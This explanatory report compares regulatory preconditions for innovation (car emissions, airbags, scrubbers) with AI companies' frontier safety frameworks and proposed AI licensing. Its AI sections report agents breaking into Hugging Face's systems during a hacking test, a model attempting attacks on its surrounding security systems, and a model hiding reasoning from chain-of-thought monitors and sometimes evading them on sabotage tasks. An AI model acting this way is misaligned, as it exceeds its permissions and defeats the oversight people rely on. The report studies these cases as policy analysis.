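Carmakers had little commercial reason to clean up exhaust, since doing so benefited everyone nearby, not just the buyer. In 1961 they voluntarily fitted cars sold in California with a device to control crankcase fumes, but they did not actively seek further controls, according to Lee, Veloso and Hounshell's *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007).

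The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, with the same cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy". Congress allowed the head of the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits by one year, but only if the companies had made "all good faith efforts" to comply and had shown that effective technology was not available in time. This gave even a company that expected to miss the deadline a reason to do research.

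The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces the reasoning of the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus. In May 1972 he refused five companies a one-year extension. The four American companies sued, and in February 1973 a federal appeals court told him to reconsider, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay was riskier than wrongly granting one. That April he granted the extension but set interim limits.

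| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim limit, 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim limit, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected most models to meet the national interim limits with engine changes. California's limits, which covered about a tenth of the country's new cars, would require a catalytic converter, an exhaust device that turns pollutants into less harmful gases. General Motors and Ford had said they could introduce converters on that scale, while Chrysler predicted that many would fail on the road. The decision held the two larger companies to their own proposal and gave every manufacturer a year's practice at making converters.

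Converters went on sale in 1975. Three-way converters, which also reduce nitrogen oxides, followed in about 1980. Congress had by then postponed the full limits again, to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for the other two pollutants, and had relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. So the industry met the original demand five or six years late, and with a weaker nitrogen oxide limit, but it did so with a technology it had resisted. American cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), which credits California's early pressure for much of the converter's spread.

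The patent record suggests that the law caused much of the research. Lee and colleagues found 2,098 American patents on car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. The yearly number climbed in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade, stayed below fifty until the late 1980s and rose again around the stricter law of 1990. Carmakers and their suppliers both responded. The researchers also compared patents with estimates of how much the equipment added to the cost of a car, and found a positive link in 1970–73 and 1990–93 but not in between. They had to assume that the cost stayed constant from 1970 to 1972, so for those years the timing of the patents is better evidence than this comparison.

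### Airbags

In 1970 the US Department of Transportation required cars to protect front-seat occupants automatically in a crash by July 1973, and all occupants a year later. In practice that meant airbags. General Motors tried them in a thousand Chevrolets and then offered them as an option, but sold only about 10,000 between 1974 and 1976. Regulators also accepted the alternative Ford preferred, an interlock that stopped the car from starting until people buckled their belts. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988, by which time buyers were willing to pay for safety.

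Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare the two rules and conclude that the difference came from politics and the way the agencies carried out the rules, not from cost or complexity. The car-safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, while the EPA needed Congress to approve any delay beyond one year, so carmakers had more to gain by fighting the safety agency. The safety agency also lost badly in court. Mashaw and Harfst, who have studied the agency's history, write that by the mid-1980s it had largely given up making rules and turned to recalling defective cars.

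In *Innovation and Technology Policy* (2007), Lee, Hounshell and Veloso object that the sale of a first airbag did not prove the technology was ready, because carmakers and parts suppliers still had to develop the system together. They also found 6,357 patents on car safety, whose number rose and fell much as emissions patents did, and more patents followed when safety rules cost more. The safety rules therefore seem to have stimulated research, and the airbag rule's main failure was in getting the results into cars.

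### Sulphur scrubbers

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from a power station's exhaust gas. London's Battersea power station had one in the 1920s. American agencies paid for research on sulphur control from 1955, yet in 1971 the United States had only three commercial units. Congress provided for national air quality standards in 1970. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found no more than four relevant American patents a year before then and at least 76 a year afterwards. In their longest series, the dates of new and expected laws explained 39 per cent of the yearly variation in patents, while public research spending explained 4 per cent.

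Deposits blocked the early scrubbers so badly that operators sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies sued, arguing that nobody had shown that the technology worked well enough to be the basis of a standard, and the EPA spent more on its own demonstrations because it feared losing the case. Companies learned how to run scrubbers once they had to. Running costs fell by about 17 per cent each time the total electricity produced with scrubbing doubled. The capital cost of a new unit halved in twenty years, and by 1989 the best units removed 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

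The rules caused delay too. A 1979 standard applied only to new and substantially rebuilt plants, so companies kept old ones running and ordered fewer scrubbers than vendors had expected. Inventors also largely abandoned methods of cleaning coal before burning it, because these removed less than 30 per cent of the sulphur and could no longer meet the standard.

The economist David Popp disagrees with Taylor and colleagues about what the pre-1990 rules achieved. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001), he matched patents with the records of individual plants. Patents granted before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not help them remove more sulphur. Later patents, granted when companies could sell unused pollution permits, did both. This fits the model, since a firm gains nothing by exceeding a fixed standard. Taylor and colleagues did find rising removal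 rates before 1990, but those could have come from operating experience, which patents do not record.

Taylor and colleagues recommend revising standards about every five years to keep research going. Popp warns that if regulators tighten a standard whenever the technology improves, a company has a reason not to improve it. That risk is smaller when separate vendors do the inventing, because a stricter standard brings them new customers. It is greatest when the applicant does its own research and has to pay to meet each stricter standard.

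### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules could make firms more competitive, because firms overlook some savings and a strict rule pushes them to find better methods. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) sets out the traditional reply that firms would already have cut pollution if doing so were profitable.

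Economists distinguish two versions of the Porter hypothesis. The weak version holds that rules cause innovation, and the strong version adds that they make firms more productive. Only the weak version matters for whether a precondition produces research. A society may reasonably demand a drug trial or a waste repository even if the firm never recovers the cost.

The weak version of the Porter hypothesis has better support. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues combined the results of 58 papers in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024) and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. Earlier studies had disagreed. In 1996, Jean Lanjouw and Ashoka Mody reported that firms' spending on compliance and their patents moved together, with a lag of about two years, but in 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found no link between the two. Taylor and colleagues distrust Lanjouw and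 Mody's result because the patent categories behind it missed almost 94 per cent of the sulphur patents that Taylor's team found.

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) reviewed 103 publications and found little consensus on the strong version. The OECD also calls the evidence inconclusive. *Can Environmental Regulation Enhance Productivity?* (Lu and Pless, 2025) found that a Chinese rule of the late 1990s raised productivity by 5 per cent on average among regulated firms in cleaner industries and left it unchanged in dirtier ones. Part of the gain came from firms closing. A rule can raise an industry's average productivity by driving out the firms that could not comply, even if the remaining firms do not improve.

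In 1990 California required carmakers to start selling zero-emission cars, but it had to relax the rule when they could not build them at a reasonable price. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, call the rule an overreach and conclude that neither side of the debate over regulation and innovation is always right.

### Five explanations tested against the cases

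In the model, five things could decide the outcome: whether the applicant can meet the condition itself, whether something valuable is waiting for approval, whether anyone can test the standard, whether the judge is independent, and whether firms believe the threat. Their effects can't be cleanly separated, because there are fewer than twenty cases and in some, such as new drugs under the 1962 law, all five were present.

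**The applicant can meet the condition itself.** This factor best explains the outcome of California's waste law, because the power companies could not have built a federal repository at any price. In West Germany, reactor owners signed storage contracts, but the repository was the state's job and still does not exist. Swedish and Swiss reactor owners, drug companies, offshore drillers and the biologists who needed a safer bacterium could all do the work themselves. The ban on supersonic flight over land set no condition that an aircraft maker could meet, and public money paid for much of the later research. Vendors did much of the inventing for scrubbers, so it is also enough if someone else can meet the condition and would profit from doing so.

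**A demand is more likely to lead to research when something valuable can't be used until it is met.** Drug companies provide the clearest comparison. They ran trials promptly for new drugs, which earned nothing before approval, but often delayed them for drugs already on sale. Finished reactors in Sweden and idle rigs in the Gulf of Mexico led to urgent efforts, while the Californian companies had only plans at stake. Strawberry growers who still had an exemption for methyl bromide had little to gain from finding a substitute. But an expensive idle asset also puts pressure on whoever decides whether the demand has been met, as it did in Sweden in 1979 but not in Switzerland.

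**The standard can be tested.** Controlled drug trials, exhaust measurements and counts of surviving bacteria leave less room for persuasion than a written report. Offshore regulators could order a company to lower its capping stack to the seabed as a test. Testing emergency cooling required a purpose-built reactor, and testing CFC substitutes required years of animal experiments. Nobody can test buried waste for 100,000 years, though Sweden's inspectors could at least have ordered drilling in the rock they approved. Nobody has tested the Barsebäck filter in a meltdown.

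**The judge is independent.** The Swedish cabinet wanted reactors running, and West Germany's government judged its own progress towards a repository. Both accepted weak evidence. The FDA and the Swiss government were harder to satisfy. An independent judge also needs expertise, and Sweden's inspectorate admitted that it knew too little geology. The EPA acquired its own technical expertise. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the assessments and hearings the agency held between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether the carmakers really could not comply. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted reactors as well as regulating them. It did tighten its cooling rules, but only after opponents had questioned its own scientists in public.

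One factor is whether firms believe the threat of regulation. Research on CFC substitutes stopped when that threat faded and restarted when it returned, although scientific alarm also fell and rose. Car-emission patents declined after the mid-1970s as deadlines slipped. *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008) cites Gerard and Lave's suggestion that Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that regulators would enforce the 1970 law. Belief can be enough even without a rule, since sulphur-control patents peaked in 1988 because inventors expected a law that Congress then failed to pass. But California's power companies had every reason to take the ban on new reactors seriously, and no research followed.

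### The cases that fit badly

Airbags fit the model badly. The carmakers could build them, stood to lose all their sales and faced a precise test, in which a dummy had to come through a 30-mile-an-hour crash without certain injuries. Weak enforcement explains why they did not install airbags, but patents on car safety rose anyway. Companies may prepare for a requirement even when the threat behind it is too weak to make them change their products.

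Switzerland fits the model only in part. Its reactors were running and the government never carried out its threat to close them, yet the owners' waste company later produced a much better proposal. The government had accepted the company's engineering and told it exactly what was missing. A partial refusal like this may work better than the model implies, because the applicant learns which research will count.

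Some of the most useful research came from people who were not seeking approval. The American government planned its emergency cooling experiment before the dispute over reactor licences, and NASA worked on quieter supersonic aircraft while the ban was in force. Roy Curtiss volunteered to breed the crippled bacterium. He and his colleagues wanted to get on with their experiments, but any laboratory could use the bacterium, so under the model each had a reason to let somebody else spend the two years developing it.

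Sweden after 1984 fits this pattern worst. Reactor owners had no more licences to win by then, yet they did far more research than under the 1977 Act. The new law was milder, but it required them to do the research, and a fee on nuclear electricity paid for it.

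## Have AI companies' own safety conditions led to better safeguards?

AI companies' own safety conditions have probably led to some better safeguards. The clearest examples are Anthropic's filters against weapons-related requests and OpenAI's closer monitoring of a model that could break into well-defended computers. But the companies write the conditions, judge whether they have met them and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to hold back even if its competitors did not. Nobody knows how much of the safety work the companies would have done anyway.

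A set of such conditions is usually called a *frontier safety framework*. In it, a company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice to produce a biological weapon, and states which safeguards it will have in place once a model has them. In stricter versions, the company also promises to hold the model back until those safeguards are ready. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes this as committing in advance to safety measures. These frameworks resemble the nuclear waste laws of the 1970s, except that the company judges its own compliance, whereas in Sweden the cabinet judged the reactor owners.

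### Anthropic's 2023 promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), restated the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what more capable models would need.

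Anthropic wanted its policy to make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that governments would act once a model reached a dangerous threshold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the copying a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks recruits who came because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

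Competitors followed with their own safety frameworks, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues. The spread of these frameworks does not show whether any company built better safeguards.

### What the companies promise now

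Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
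- People inside an AI company or a government rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic results.
- Models can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including research on AI itself.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits itself only to its own plans. For automated research, it recommends that developers show that even a state-backed team could not do much more harm by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all important development work, and submit its published risk reports to an outside expert.

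OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), although OpenAI (2026) added a second document in May to cover Californian and European rules. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but it must announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

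Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025. The company tests models for early signs that they are approaching what it calls critical capability levels. If a model has reached a level for misuse, the company releases it to the general public only after an internal body accepts a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The September revision extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind also warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

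### Filters against weapons requests

In February 2026, Anthropic reviewed its first two and a half years under the policy and concluded that the policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Its main example is a set of *classifiers*, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers. They block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the misuse that level 3 was mainly meant to prevent.

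The dates support this claim. In October 2024, when no Claude model needed level 3 safeguards, Anthropic published a plan for them. The plan, recorded in the company's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), combined limits on access, filters that act as the model writes, slower checks afterwards, and quick repairs when someone finds a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the safeguards. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on the level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold. Without the threshold, it would have had less reason to spend months on filters for a danger that nobody had demonstrated.

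The evidence on security is weaker. Level 3 also required Anthropic to protect the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed that requirement. It had explicitly excluded defending against only those insiders who were highly sophisticated and working for a state, and the revision extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor. Outsiders cannot tell whether it clarified a badly written footnote or reduced the requirement to match the security Anthropic already had.

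Anthropic also reported that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that neither lapse added much risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

The thresholds were less useful for settling arguments about danger. They left much more room for dispute than the exhaust limits in grams per mile that carmakers faced. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing such a test does not show that a novice could make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company responded by adding safeguards when in doubt, but it admits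 that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading others to do the same.

By late 2025 Anthropic also found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research, and the judgement was more subjective than the company liked. It therefore promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubt led to more analysis, though not directly to a stronger safeguard.

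Since the February rewrite, Anthropic has also set itself public goals that carry no penalty for failure. One was to be as good at finding jailbreaks of its weapons filters as all the outsiders in its *bug bounty*, a scheme that pays people for reporting weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing its findings with those of the bounties it had run since April. Anthropic set the goal and graded the result, but the comparison with outside attackers makes this a more demanding test than a written assurance.

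### OpenAI's first Critical model

In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

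On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing only the activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the slowdown to the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that no leading laboratory had slowed down before because of its own model's capabilities.

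*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes extensive changes at OpenAI. The company isolated research computers from the internet and from one another, so that one break-in would not give access to the rest. Automated monitors began to check the models' reasoning and actions. If a monitor reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

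OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement. The framework had called for a halt until the company specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra and continued smaller training runs and tests under stricter controls. Arguably, it met the condition by specifying those controls almost at once and pausing whatever fell short of them. However, outsiders had no published Critical standard to check the safeguards against, because OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and in mid-August 2026 it still described an update as future work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to a Critical model.

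By OpenAI's own measurements, the safeguards improved. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

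However, OpenAI was relying more on monitoring while its newest model, Astra, was becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, even on sabotage tasks.

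### How firm the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of what companies have promised. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions about them. For each framework and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, quotations from the framework and their reasoning.

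Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have closed much of the gap by copying one another. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses in development, and did not make clear who had the final decision. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

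These scores are based on company documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues also looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. The low scores are best read as a measure of how little an outsider could hold the companies to.

Two months later, Anthropic, the company with the highest score, withdrew its firmest promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The February 2026 version replaced this commitment with the split between company plans and industry recommendations. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

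Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

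The argument about competitors is serious. The countries in the ozone treaty dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade with countries outside it, which no AI company can do to its rivals. But Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation. A firm that faces a nearly impossible rule gives up on research in the investment model, but a firm that wrote the rule can change it instead. Mowshowitz's commentary on the rewrite, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything.

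Competition does not explain every revision. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework covers. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) singled out this change. OpenAI explained that the framework is for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that society as a whole has to deal with persuasion.

### November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. If effective computing power would otherwise grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold, as much as it would have grown in two years. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment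 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's *alignment*, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it to research how to make later models more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that it may extend the delay if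 it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The delay weakens Anthropic's case for the February rewrite, since the company has now held back alone in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to mind, as its shares rose by about 7 per cent that morning. But Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects more broadly that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safety practices, and he considers even the best of those practices badly inadequate.

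On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

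The report can be read in two ways. If the companies are holding these models back, their conditions or their judgement is restraining them. But nine months of revised policies and new monitoring have not produced safeguards that their own staff trust for the strongest models. Staff are also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. A condition on release does not stop a company from using a dangerous model in its own research, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

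### Did the thresholds cause the safeguards?

Companies set their thresholds at the point where a model becomes dangerous, which is also when they have the most other reasons to add safeguards. If an Anthropic model helped someone make a biological weapon, the company would face lawsuits and lose customers, whatever its policy required. The timing of a safeguard therefore cannot show whether the company added it because of the threshold or because of the danger.

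| Safeguard | Link to a threshold | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons filters, 2025 | Planned seven months ahead and switched on when Anthropic could not rule out the threshold | Fear of a disaster and its legal and commercial consequences |
| OpenAI's isolation of research computers, 2026 | Stricter for Astra after 7 August | Began in response to the Hugging Face break-in |
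| OpenAI's monitoring of all Astra work with tools, 2026 | Required from the day OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating | The break-in, a few weeks earlier |
| Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks, 2026 | None; a public goal without a penalty | The company's wish to keep ahead of skilled attackers |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay, 2026 | Came three weeks after the company said it had met the research threshold | Criticism from staff, former staff and protesters |

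OpenAI had begun to isolate its research computers before it suspected that Astra was Critical, so the break-in was the main reason for that change. The additional monitoring began on the day of the finding and applied specifically to Astra, which is good evidence that the threshold mattered. OpenAI attributes the changes to both the break-in and the finding.

A comparison group, like the one Dugoua used to measure research on ozone-safe chemicals, would help show whether the frameworks led to better safeguards, but by 2025 the best-known developers all had frameworks. Anthropic notes that some other companies built weapons filters similar to its own, but it's unclear whether they copied Anthropic or reacted to the same danger at about the same time.

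A company can amend its conditions, so meeting them is also weak evidence that they had an effect. The clearest evidence would be a framework making a company do something expensive that it would otherwise have avoided, with no accident to explain the change. Anthropic's weapons filters come closest, because nobody had yet used a Claude model to make the weapons they target. But Anthropic describes the filters' cost as reasonable, and before the more expensive levels applied, it gave up its promise to pause.

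## Which licensing conditions are proposed for frontier AI?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. The strictest proposal would impose a worldwide ban on *superintelligence*, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, until scientists agree that it is safe. The mildest is a bill that would leave a model on sale unless the government convinced a court that it was about to cause a catastrophe. The proposals differ in their safety standards and in whether developers must wait while safety is uncertain.

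### The law in December 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before passing it to *trusted partners*, organisations that get early access, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order expressly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI".

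*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework for these reviews, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

Officials can also stop a model with export controls. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The controls worked like a moratorium for a few weeks at most, although no published rule had specified how well the safeguards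 had to work.

On 29 September Trump issued a second order alongside an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not binding, but on 3 December the companies and the chairs of a White House task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

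California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws that require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model under these laws. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

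The European Union's AI Act imposes more duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It can also tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but developers do not need its permission to release one.

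China comes closer to approval regulation. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, but the assessment mostly concerns banned content.

### A halt until the science is ready

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The signatories want governments to ban work on building superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

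A developer could not meet this condition by itself. It could do much of the necessary research, but it could not decide whether scientists agreed or the public approved. The signatories did not say who would decide, so a government that adopted their wording would still have to appoint someone to do so.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and run its governing council. The coalition would limit training according to how many operations it takes:

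- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would have to accept monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers would need no permission.

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models.

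Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking the specialised chips that developers need for training. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a secret project that stayed within the chip limit could hardly exceed the training limit. The coalition would also restrict research on better training methods, because these would let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

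The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence without catastrophic risk, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

### Limits on the pace

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a response. The bill would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can do such research, but this tracking would not restrict developers. The AI Futures Project,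 a forecasting group, and Amodei followed with pacing proposals in August and September.

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House published as a discussion draft in early December, is the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. Under the bill, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources that companies put into developing frontier models. It could also require a stated level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

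A pace limit can restrict a company even when all its models have passed their safety tests, because the limit is meant to give people time to understand each advance. It therefore works more like the ozone treaty's scheduled cuts than like a drug trial.

### Testing before release

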